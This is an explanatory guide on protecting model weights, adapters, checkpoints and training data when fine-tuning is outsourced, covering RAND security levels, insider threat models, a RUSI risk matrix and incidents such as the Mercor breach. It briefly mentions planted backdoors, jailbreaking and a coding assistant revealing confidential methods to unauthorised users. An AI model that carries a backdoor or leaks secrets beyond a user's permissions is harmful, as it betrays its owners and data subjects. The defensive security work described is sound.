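# Keeping Model Weights and Training Data Confidential When Fine-Tuning Is Outsourced

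## What outsourced fine-tuning is and what it exposes

In outsourced fine-tuning, an organisation uses outside people or companies to adapt an AI model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A bank might want a general language model to learn its compliance rules, or an AI developer might hire a contractor's engineers to make its newest model better at drafting contracts. For fine-tuning, someone's machines must hold both the model and the dataset, and outsourcing puts the model, the data or both within reach of people their owner does not employ.

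Outsourced fine-tuning commonly involves four roles. The weight owner owns the model, the data owner owns the data, and the host runs the machines used for tuning. Outside staff work on the tuning but are paid by a third party. One company can hold several of these roles, and who can see what depends mostly on how the roles are divided.

### Weights, adapters and checkpoints

A language model on disk is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model predicts text well. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) singles out the weights from an AI company's other secrets because they hold the end result of the computing power, data and research that went into training. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who copies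 the weights avoids those costs, but still needs computing power to run the model, which is cheap by comparison, and the model's architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together. RAND notes that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

Model weights are stored in ordinary files, so an owner cannot recall a copy once someone else has it. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Whoever has the copy can run it on any suitable machine without contacting the owner, and the owner cannot turn it off. A company can replace stolen passwords, but it has no equivalent remedy for a stolen model. A court can order a thief to delete the file but can hardly check how many other copies exist. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked and could not be recalled.

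The size of the weights file is less of an obstacle than it seems. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, according to Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026). Rounding each weight to four bits shrinks the file to 35 GB and reduces accuracy by roughly 2 to 5%, by Harvard Edge's estimate. The smaller version fits in the memory of a single 80 GB Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, while the full one does not. A safeguard that relies on the size of the weights therefore has to work even when the file is only 35 GB.

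Fine-tuning can change every weight, in which case the result is another 140 GB file. The cheaper method is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original weights stay fixed. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. As Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* explains it, LoRA replaces each grid of original weights W with

W′ = W + γBA

where B is a tall, narrow grid, A is a short, wide one and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Only A and B change during training. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns it holds about 67 million numbers; with a "rank" of 16 (the width of B and the height of A), A and B together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and reasoning problems, and fell behind once the dataset outgrew what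 the adapter could store. Many outsourced jobs fall within that range.

Adapters are small enough to copy easily. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, lists a 20-million-parameter adapter at about 38 MiB, or two bytes per parameter. At that rate, a 160-million-parameter adapter takes 320 MB, less than 0.25% of the size of the 140 GB model. An adapter doesn't work without the original model, so a thief who has only the adapter gains little unless the original is public.

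The adapter also carries traces of the training data. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much an adapter can store by training adapters on sequences of random tokens (the units of text a model reads). General knowledge doesn't help predict random tokens, so any improvement in predicting them had to come from memory. LoRA adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. At that rate, an adapter with 160 million parameters would store 40 to 68 MB, which is 2 to 3.4% of a 2 GB training text by raw size and a larger share of its content, since text compresses well. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because Tan and colleagues trained the adapters to memorise as much as they could, using models of 1.5 billion weights or fewer. It is still enough room for many names and account numbers, so a data owner has reason to treat the adapter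 as confidential even where the weight owner does not.

Training an adapter still requires loading a complete copy of the original model wherever the tuning happens, because the machine has to run the whole model at every step to work out how the adapter should change. That copy takes 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, or about 35 GB if the engineers train the adapter on top of a four-bit version, a common method known as QLoRA.

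Training also leaves files behind. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which training can resume after a crash. Besides the weights, the checkpoint holds the state of the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to move each weight at each step. The usual optimizers, of the Adam family, keep two running averages for every weight. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, calculate that these averages and a second, higher-precision copy of the weights make the checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that means about 980 GB. Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026), in *DataStates-LLM*, measured about the same ratio for a 13-billion-parameter model, with 25 GB of parameters and 148 GB of optimizer state.

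Checkpoints matter for confidentiality because a full checkpoint contains the entire model. When Sun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical papers with ordinary settings, the checkpoints took up 1.8 TB. At the sevenfold ratio, that is about sixteen complete copies of the model on one storage system. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes looking for an extra, less well-guarded copy. Adapter training reduces this exposure because a checkpoint then needs to hold only the adapter and its optimizer state, which take up a little over 2 GB for an adapter of 160 million parameters.

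Now suppose that the owner of the 70-billion-parameter model brings in 12 outside engineers for 84 days to train that adapter on 2 GB of text. These are the files at stake:

| File | Size | What a copy gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 16 bits per weight | 140 GB | The whole model |
| Original model, 4 bits per weight | 35 GB | The whole model, slightly less accurate |
| Checkpoint from full fine-tuning | about 980 GB | The whole model, ready for further training |
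| Adapter, 160 million parameters | 320 MB | The tuned behaviour, for anyone who has the original model, and traces of the data |
| Training text | 2 GB | The data itself |

The engineers will also learn things that no file contains, such as which training recipes failed, and technical barriers around files do little to keep that knowledge from spreading. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that such know-how, unlike weights, has no single digital form to protect, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

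### Three arrangements

In the first arrangement, the outside staff work on the weight owner's systems, in person or remotely. The weight owner is also the host, so it controls the accounts, machines and logs. The data usually belongs to it or to one of its customers. By default, the 12 engineers can see whatever their accounts can open. On an ordinary research cluster, a tuning job runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, so an account that can start one can normally also read the weight file and the dataset. The firm that employs the engineers does not need to see either.

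The weight owner can narrow this exposure considerably by putting a restricted interface between the engineers and the weight file. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the best-defended AI developers, lists fine-tuning among the tasks whose systems need direct access to the weights, but the engineers don't necessarily need the same access. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights.

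In the second arrangement, the data owner sends its data to a provider that holds the weights. The data owner never receives the original model and typically uses the tuned one over the internet. The provider's machines have to handle the data in readable form, so by default the provider's administrators can read it, and the data owner depends on the provider's internal controls and contract to keep it confidential.

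Large cloud companies often separate the host from the developer of the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, copies developers' models into accounts that its Bedrock team runs and the developers cannot enter. For tuning, AWS makes a private copy of the model for the customer and promises not to share the customer's data with the developer. Microsoft likewise promises that training data is not available to OpenAI or other model developers, and that the tuned model is for the customer's use alone. These commitments limit the developer's access but not the host's. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" design, in which AWS's own operators have no access, but reserves the right to store or review model inputs and outputs in limited circumstances. All of this comes from the companies' own descriptions of their services.

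In the third arrangement, the weights and data are both on the machines of a third party, such as a specialist tuning firm or a rented data centre. By default, this host can read both. Encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but an ordinary processor has to work on decrypted data, which whoever administers the machine can read from memory. If either owner's engineers can log in, they may also be able to read the other owner's files. Some processors can shield a running job from the machine's operator, though Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI chips fall short of their standard's requirements and that chip makers do not promise protection against physical attack.

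### RAND's five security levels

How much protection any of these arrangements needs depends on who might attack it. The vocabulary that most of the field uses for this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts and searched the record of past attacks, and arrived at 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories. They run from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and attackers have already used the great majority of them against real targets. RAND then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop:

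- **SL1** stops amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and more experienced ones who attack at random.
- **SL2** stops most professional attackers who are looking for an easy target and will spend only moderate effort on this one.
- **SL3** stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- **SL4** stops most of the standard operations of the world's leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, the sort they can run more than 100 times a year.
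- **SL5** could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. For outsourcing, the important step is from SL2 to SL3. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, meaning people who misuse legitimate access, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Outside staff have legitimate access, so if they can reach the weights, SL3 is the lowest level that addresses the insider risk.

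RAND's scale covers the theft of weights but not the confidentiality of training data, so a high level does not assure data owners that their data is protected. The scale also rests on expert judgement, and the experts agreed far more about the lower levels than the upper ones. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the belief that the SL3 measures would suffice against anyone to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

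RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. They describe the attacker at that level as the equivalent of 1,000 people with years to work and up to $1 billion. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and said that none of this was public. A tuning firm that claims to offer SL3 is claiming to match some of the best-resourced companies in the industry, and a client would do well to ask for a list of its security measures.

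### A financial consultancy in 2023

Detailed public accounts of outsourced tuning are rare. Dennis Moreau, a security strategist at Intel, gave one in *Generative AI*, a talk at a computer security conference. He described a 2023 engagement in which a third party tuned a language model for a global consultancy that serves the financial sector. This engagement was an example of the third arrangement above. The training data included personal information covered by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and confidential material about the security of the consultancy's clients. The tuned model was for internal use only.

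The two main threats on Moreau's list were leaks of private information and loss of intellectual property, and the safeguards followed from them. The data was pseudonymized before training, with codes replacing identities, and a later step in the design restored the identities once the tuned model was in use. The data was encrypted in storage and in transit. The tuning ran on isolated computing, network and storage equipment. Customers could use the same AI chips one after another but never at the same time. The host had to log all privileged access, meaning access with administrator rights, and keep the logs. It wiped the storage before and after the job, and at the end it destroyed the data, its copy of the model and all intermediate files, which would include any checkpoints. Before the model went into use, testers checked its performance and whether it leaked private information.

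Moreau reported that the project met the client's regulatory requirements and stayed within its risk tolerance, and that the platform later became a product. This is good evidence that a regulated business could accept such an arrangement in 2023, but much weaker evidence that the arrangement would have withstood an attack. The slides give no results from any attempt to break in and no figures from the leak tests. Most of the measures also depended on the host's honesty. Wiping a disk removes the copies on it, and the logs might show that an administrator had opened a file, but neither would recover data that somebody had copied during the job. Moreau told the conference that AI security was far from finished.

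## Working out who could take the weights or the data

A threat model is a written list of what somebody could take from a project, who could take it, why they would want to and what they would need. The consultancy that Moreau described had a short one, with leaks of private information and loss of intellectual property at the top. Those entries don't identify who might cause the losses, which matters because many safeguards work against only some people. A background check may keep a thief off the project, but it won't stop a stranger who has stolen an honest engineer's password. A more useful list has a line for each person or group that can reach something valuable.

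### Assets, access, motives and means

The obvious assets are the model, its checkpoints, the adapter and the training text. The list should also include the know-how that engineers pick up, and passwords and login tokens, which give access to everything else. It helps to note who would be harmed if each item leaked. The weight owner suffers most if the model leaks and the data owner if the text does, so they may rank the same risks differently.

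The list of people with access should be based on what their accounts can open, which is often more than their tasks require. It should also include people outside the project team. If outside staff use laptops from their own employer, that employer's IT department can usually control the laptops, and so can anyone who slips malicious code into the software on them. In its study of AI know-how, RAND lists 44 routes of attack, including vendors with access to information and outside code that an organisation builds into its own software.

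Common motives are money, a better job at a competitor, a grudge, loyalty to a state and curiosity. Careless people can also expose the weights or data without any motive.

RAND measures an attacker's means in people, time and money. An amateur operation has one person with limited security expertise, several days and up to $1,000. A skilled opportunist has several weeks and $10,000. A crime syndicate has about ten experienced professionals, several months and $1 million, and a routine operation by a leading state agency has 100 specialists, a year and $10 million. RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates. Insiders have far less money and skill, but they start with access that a syndicate would have to gain, and RAND judges that a robust defence against either takes a similar investment.

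### Four kinds of insider

Insiders include people who misuse their own access and people whose access someone else misuses. For outsourced tuning, it helps to separate four kinds of insider, because a safeguard that stops one may not affect another.

Thieves who already have access act for their own ends, which may be to sell a file, impress a new employer or get back at an old one. They don't have to break in, and much of what they do looks like ordinary work until they copy something.

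Other insiders take files because someone else wants them. RAND's list of ways to get such an insider includes bribing, extorting or seducing a person who already has access, and placing a candidate who applies for the job in order to steal. This insider has both an employee's access and a sponsor's planning and money, so RAND's modest estimate of an insider's resources doesn't apply. Outsourcing gives the sponsor another company in which to place a candidate, and because that company does the hiring, the weight owner may never interview the person.

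Careless insiders can expose data or methods without meaning any harm, by copying a dataset to a convenient folder or explaining a training method to a friend at another company. The experts RAND consulted considered human sources the most pressing category of threat to know-how, and they counted staff who accidentally reveal information in casual conversation or a conference talk among those sources.

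The last kind is the person whose credentials someone else has obtained. The real attacker may be on another continent, but the login appears to come from an approved engineer. RAND's experts rated exposed credentials and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) as feasible even for amateurs, since both depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

### RUSI's risk categories and matrix

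In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a more detailed list of risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert. The paper addresses a related problem: AI developers increasingly let outside evaluators test their closed models, and the access that makes a test informative also creates risks. The framework draws on three workshops and individual consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of leading AI developers. Google supported the project.

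Hurel and colleagues define seven categories of risk. Model theft means getting a working copy, either by copying the weights or by distillation, which is training another model on the first one's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a model was made to build a similar one. Accidental exposure can happen without an attacker. Credential compromise is the misuse of someone's login details, and access persistence is access that continues after the authorised period. Model manipulation alters the model itself, for example by adding a hidden backdoor, while jailbreaking gets an unaltered model to ignore its safety training. These last two categories concern what the model does more than who has it. Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of the model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks.

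The matrix then rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. High means that the access is a primary mechanism, without which the attack would be much harder. Medium means that it helps substantially, and low that it helps indirectly. The report's summary counts six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows, partly because it separates reading a model's internals from changing them. These are the ratings for the seven categories, with a dash where the authors give none:

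| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
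| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools and software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Much of this carries over to tuning. Evaluators and tuning staff are both outsiders with temporary access to someone else's model, and Hurel and colleagues count fine-tuning as a way of changing model internals. But tuning staff often have several kinds of access at once. On an ordinary cluster, they can change the model, read it and open the training data. If we take the highest rating from the rows for those three kinds of access, every column is "high" except credentials, which is "medium". The matrix is therefore more useful for comparing restrictions than for rating the default. For example, if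 the engineers can start tuning jobs but cannot read the weights, the rating for theft falls from high to medium.

Hurel and colleagues are concerned about the developer's own training data mainly because it could help a rival rebuild the model. Their categories fit poorly when the data belongs to someone else. None of the categories covers an engineer who deliberately copies a bank's customer records, so a data owner needs to add that risk to the list.

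The authors also give insiders too little attention for this purpose. They name states and competitors as the main actors behind model theft, and mention insiders only under reconstruction and manipulation. They don't rate the persistence risk for people who can read weights or training data, although an engineer whose account still works after the job could go on reading both. A dash in the matrix is not a sign of safety. The authors list credential compromise elsewhere among the risks of connected tools, where login tokens are kept, but the matrix has no rating for it.

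The ratings are expert judgements, which the authors call indicative. They also acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents.

### The public record

Only one of the best-documented incidents clearly involved the loss of weights. In February 2023 Meta gave LLaMA, a language model, to approved outside researchers, and the full model later appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure because Meta did not intend to publish the model. From an owner's point of view, it looks more like a mixture of exposure by Meta, which distributed the files without adequate protection, and a leak by whoever posted them. Approving the recipients did not protect the files once they had been handed over.

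A smaller leak came from tuning work itself. In July 2025 Business Insider revealed that a contractor for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had carelessly left a folder open to the public, with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the models. According to Hurel and colleagues, there was no evidence that anyone had misused the folder's contents, which did not include weights.

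The Mercor breach of spring 2026 was much larger. Mercor, an American company, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. On 24 March, according to the news site TechInformed, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The code was meant to steal login credentials, and Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In a threat model, this attack belongs with stolen credentials, and it came through software that Mercor had no particular reason to distrust.

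It is less clear what the attackers took. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have about 4 TB of Mercor's data, including 939 GB of source code. The gang posted samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan says there are unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were exposed, and TechInformed notes that Mercor declined to say whether anyone had accessed customer data. None of these accounts mentions model weights.

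Mercor's customers nevertheless took the possibility seriously. Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers and the company was discussing double its valuation of the previous October. A client therefore can't rely on the fear of losing business to keep a supplier careful.

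A supplier that records its workers' screens builds up an archive of its clients' confidential work, and that archive belongs on the list of assets. Lawsuits against Mercor allege that the company monitored its contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. A small group in a private online chat began using it the same day. The group worked out the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg. Bloomberg also reported that the group used knowledge of Anthropic's practices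 that hackers had obtained in the Mercor breach, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The group also had help from an insider. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly got in with that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The case is hard to place among the four kinds because the credentials belonged to a real worker, but nobody seems to have stolen them. The group described its motive as curiosity, so a threat model that listed only spies and criminals would have left it out.

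The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access. The account of how it got that access comes from Bloomberg's reporting. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own core systems. Anthropic gave no indication in that statement that its monitoring had caught the group before the journalists did, two weeks after the group started. The group could use the model, and an owner can cut off that kind of access. The reports do not say that the group copied the weights.

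Two other cases concern employees rather than outside staff. In February 2025 US prosecutors expanded their charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, to include economic espionage as well as theft of trade secrets. According to Hurel and colleagues, they accused him of taking information about the hardware and software behind the data centres where Google trains AI models. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. Ding's case is the clearest example here of deliberate theft, though he took documents containing know-how, not weights. An owner's legal remedies after such a theft depend on the contract as well as the courts.

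In October 2026, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported an alleged attempt to make recordings at OpenAI in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*. Researchers told the reporters that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. The allegation does not prove that anyone obtained a secret. If it is true, know-how was a more likely target than weights, since a recording device can pick up a discussion of training methods but not 140 GB of weights.

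These cases are better evidence of how outsiders get in than of how often they succeed. Journalists or the attackers themselves exposed several of them, but a thief who copies weights for private use has no reason to tell anyone, so the cases don't show that theft of weights is rare.

### Why know-how is harder to contain than files

RAND's July 2026 study of know-how covers "algorithmic insights", its term for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to run. These insights are valuable because their gains accumulate. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

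An owner can keep weights on a small number of servers and off everyone's laptop, which RAND expects from SL2 upwards. Know-how is harder to contain because it spreads as people work. The same training method may exist in code, in a design document, in a chat thread and in the memory of everyone who helped develop it, so securing the code alone doesn't protect it. RAND identifies several properties that affect how easily an insight can leak, including how complex it is, how many people need it and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished model. An insight's value does not appear to be strongly linked to how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism behind today's language models transformed the field, but someone could explain the idea in a phone call.

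Protecting know-how also changes which attacks matter. RAND lists 44 attack routes, including six it added to cover know-how, such as reading over someone's shoulder, getting people to reveal information in conversation and learning from former employees. RAND also warns that an AI coding assistant with broad access to a company's code might reveal confidential methods to a user without permission to see them. An outside engineer could come across a secret this way without looking for it.

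Stolen weights can be used immediately but don't improve, whereas a stolen training method can be used to improve one model after another. A method isn't much use to someone who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but fine-tuning methods require relatively little of all three. RAND points out that small teams can afford to fine-tune publicly available models. The 12 engineers will therefore learn the kind of method that is easiest to reuse elsewhere.

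A supplier's workers may soon have an opportunity to pass on what they learned from a client, because suppliers often work for competitors. Mercor already serves OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it hopes to win more customers in Asia, including Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A worker who moves from one client's project to the next can leak information without intending to, because some of what the first client paid to learn will have become part of how that person works.

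RAND mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. The recommendation rests on the judgement of 20 experts, who broadly agreed on it but disagreed about more expensive measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Specialists in conventional cybersecurity were more doubtful about those measures than people with intelligence backgrounds. Dividing knowledge can also hinder tuning, because an engineer who cannot see why an earlier run failed may repeat it.

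### A threat model for the 12 engineers

For the 12 outside engineers tuning the 70-billion-parameter model, suppose that the weight owner also hosts the work, that the training text belongs to one of its customers, and that the engineers log in from laptops that their employer manages. Before anyone adds safeguards, the threat model might look like this:

| Who | Possible motive | Within reach | What they would need |
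|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer acting alone | Money, a new job, a grudge, curiosity | The model, checkpoints, adapter, training text and know-how | Their own account and somewhere to put the files |
| An engineer working for a sponsor, willingly or not | The sponsor's: a rival's commercial gain or a state's interest | The same | The same account, with the sponsor's money and planning |
| A careless engineer | None | Anything they copy or talk about | An open folder or a conversation |
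| An outsider with an engineer's credentials | Resale, extortion, espionage | Everything that the engineer's account can open | A deceptive message, or malicious code on the laptop |
| The engineers' employer | Reusing the work for other clients | Know-how, and anything on the laptops | Ordinary control of its own equipment |
| The weight owner's administrators | The same as for any employee | All the files, and possibly the logs | Administrator rights |
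| A former engineer, after day 84 | A new employer's interest | Know-how, and the files if the account still works | A good memory, or a login that nobody closed |

The table has more rows than a list of 12 names would suggest, and three of them describe people outside the tuning team. It also shows that the weight owner and the data owner have different priorities. The worst case for the weight owner is that someone copies the model, while the data owner's is that someone copies the 2 GB of text, which is easier to carry and which the engineers may want to open regularly to check its quality.

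The public record is too thin to put a probability on each line, but a rough calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose each engineer had a 1% chance of stealing or leaking the model during the job, and that these chances were independent. The chance of at least one loss would be

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

If only three of the engineers could reach the weights, the overall risk would be about 3%. The 1% risk per engineer is an invented figure, but for any small probability the overall risk grows almost in proportion to the number of people with access.

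The assumption of independence is reasonable for thieves acting alone but poor for stolen credentials, because all 12 engineers probably use the same software on laptops from the same employer. One malicious update could compromise all 12 laptops on the same day. Removing nine people's access to the weights would then reduce the risk by much less than calculated, because the attacker needs only one account that still has access. The risk from stolen credentials therefore depends more on what each account can do than on how many accounts there are.

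The owner also has to decide how powerful a sponsor to plan for. If a comparable model is free to download, a state agency has little reason to spend $10 million stealing this one, so SL3, which covers insiders and criminal groups, is a reasonable target for the weights. If the model is well ahead of anything public, the owner should plan for SL4 or prevent the engineers from accessing the weights. The owner has to decide separately how to protect the customer's text, since it may be worth stealing even if the model is not.

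## Choosing how much access the outside staff need

Withholding access is the cheapest safeguard because the owner doesn't have to pay to protect access that nobody has. If an engineer cannot open the weight file, a rival cannot get it by bribing them, and a hacker cannot get it by stealing their password. The owner should therefore work out what access the job requires before spending money on isolated networks or background checks.

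Hurel and colleagues describe three levels of access for evaluators. At the first, they can send the model questions and read its answers. The second adds the ability to fine-tune on chosen data and a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave each token. The third gives access to everything, including the weights. Much outsourced tuning would fall within the second level, but that level is too broad to be a useful guide because it covers both someone who uploads a dataset and someone who controls every training step.

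The five options below form a finer scale, ordered from the most exposure of the weights to the least. Exposure of the training text follows a different order, because people with no access to the model may still spend all day reading the data.

### Handing over a full copy

The weight owner can send the weights to the outside firm, which tunes the model on its own machines. The firm's engineers can do any research or debugging they like. They can also keep a copy of the model indefinitely, and so can anyone who breaks into the firm's network.

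Giving outside staff a copy of the weights makes sense when the weights are already public, because the copy reveals nothing secret. Only the data, the adapter and the know-how then need protection. An organisation that is free to choose its model should consider early whether a public one would be good enough.

### Working on the weights inside the owner's environment

Outside engineers can instead log in to the weight owner's machines and work on the model there. They keep most of the freedom of having a full copy. They can look at activations (the numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next), rewrite the training code and trace a crash to the calculation that caused it. They lose some convenience if the owner has to approve any software they bring in. They could still copy out anything the environment fails to block, so this option depends heavily on isolated networks and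 machines that run only signed code.

Blocking the engineers from opening the weight file gives less protection than it seems to if they can still run their own programs on these machines, because whoever writes the training program decides what it does with the weights it loads. Whether the engineers' code runs on a machine that holds the weights matters more than whether they can open the file.

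### Controlling the training through an interface

A training interface keeps the engineers' code and the weights on different machines. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* documents a commercial service of this kind. The customer writes a training program that runs on an ordinary computer without AI chips, and the program sends requests to the company's servers, which hold the model and do the heavy calculation. There are four main requests:

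- **forward_backward** sends a batch of examples and a loss function, which is a formula for how wrong the model's predictions are. The server runs the examples through the model and calculates gradients, which indicate how to adjust each trainable weight.
- **optim_step** applies those adjustments.
- **sample** generates text from the model as tuned so far.
- **save_state** stores a checkpoint on the server.

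Engineers can repeat these requests to carry out most common kinds of training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the program rewards the good ones. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, and none of these requests returns the original weights.

Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* reference page gives more detail on what these requests return. Engineers who write their own loss function receive log-probabilities, which measure the probability the model assigned to each token. The page also lists gradients among the results of a training request, although its examples read only the loss and summary figures. A weight owner who builds a similar interface for a secret model would be safer keeping gradients on the server, because they are calculated from the hidden weights and carry some information about them.

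Engineers using this interface cannot see activations, so they cannot study the model's internals or write a loss function that depends on them. They also cannot change the architecture, and the reference page lists only the Adam optimizer. If a server fault disrupts training, they can report strange results, but someone at the host has to find the cause.

Customers can normally download what they have trained. Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights* explains that the archive holds the adapter and its configuration, and that the customer merges the adapter with a separate copy of the original model to get a complete model. If the original model is public, the download matters only to the data owner, whose text may have left traces in the adapter. Thinking Machines also provides a command that uploads an adapter to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The upload is private by default,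 but one option makes it public.

The same interface can serve a model whose weights are secret. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Thinking Machines offered a new 594-billion-parameter model for tuning on Tinker while its weights were still closed. The company withheld checkpoint downloads until the weights' release, which it planned for the following week. This shows that the arrangement works in practice, but a week of secrecy is a weak test of whether it would stop a determined thief.

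A weight owner can use this approach without sending its model to a company like Thinking Machines. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* shows a Tinker-style training program working with a server at another address, and Together AI's *API Reference* describes a training server that accepts similar requests. Together AI's server can train either an adapter or the full weights, and if it trains the full weights, the owner would have to block checkpoint downloads. Baseten's similar interface lists checkpoint download as a separate function, so an owner could probably leave it out without affecting training.

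Moving the engineers' program away from the weights can give the engineers more access to the training text, because a program that runs on an engineer's laptop needs the text there too. That suits a data owner whose own employees do the tuning, but with outside engineers, it puts the text on a machine that another company controls. To avoid this, the weight owner can run the engineers' programs on a second group of its own machines, which hold the text but not the weights, and give the engineers only a remote view of the screen. It can also separate people by task. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes projects whose data and training runs are open only to their members.

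### Submitting jobs to a managed service

A managed fine-tuning service takes a dataset and a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data, and runs the whole job. According to AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*, Amazon's Bedrock service gives the customer files of training and validation metrics but keeps the tuned model in storage that AWS controls.

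Staff learn less about the model this way than through a training interface, because they see summary figures and finished answers but don't control each step. They also learn less about how to train one. They can't write their own loss function or try a method that the service doesn't offer. When a run fails to improve the model, they can change the data or the settings, but they may never find out what went wrong.

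The customer also can't confirm that the provider did the work as agreed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider could cut corners or plant a backdoor. It presents AFTune, a system in which the provider records digital fingerprints of the model's state at intervals during training. The customer later picks some of those intervals, and a TEE, a processor feature that shields the calculation from the provider, repeats them to check whether the results match. This can catch skipped or altered training, but it wouldn't reveal that somebody had made an extra copy of the training data.

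A provider can also withdraw a managed service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company has refused new fine-tuning customers on its self-serve platform since May 2026, and that active customers will be unable to start jobs after 6 January 2027. Models already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. An 84-day project that started in early December 2026 would be unable to start new jobs before it was halfway through.

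### Preparing data and evaluations only

Outside staff can write and correct examples, design tests and judge the tuned model's answers while the weight owner's employees run the tuning. Under this arrangement, the outside staff cannot copy the weights or the adapter. They don't need to know which training methods the owner uses, although they will learn from the examples and tests what the owner wants the model to become good at. Mercor's experts had roughly this level of access, and the breach there still alarmed its customers.

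Limiting outside staff to data preparation slows research. An engineer with a training interface can test an idea in an afternoon, while someone preparing data has to wait for an employee to run the job and report back. The outside staff also can't tell whether a disappointing score came from their examples or from the training settings.

This option protects the text least, because people who clean customer records normally have to read them. If the outside staff are writing cleaning software, the data owner can give them a small set of invented records to develop it on, then have one of its own employees run the finished program on the real records.

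### Tuning a stand-in for the model

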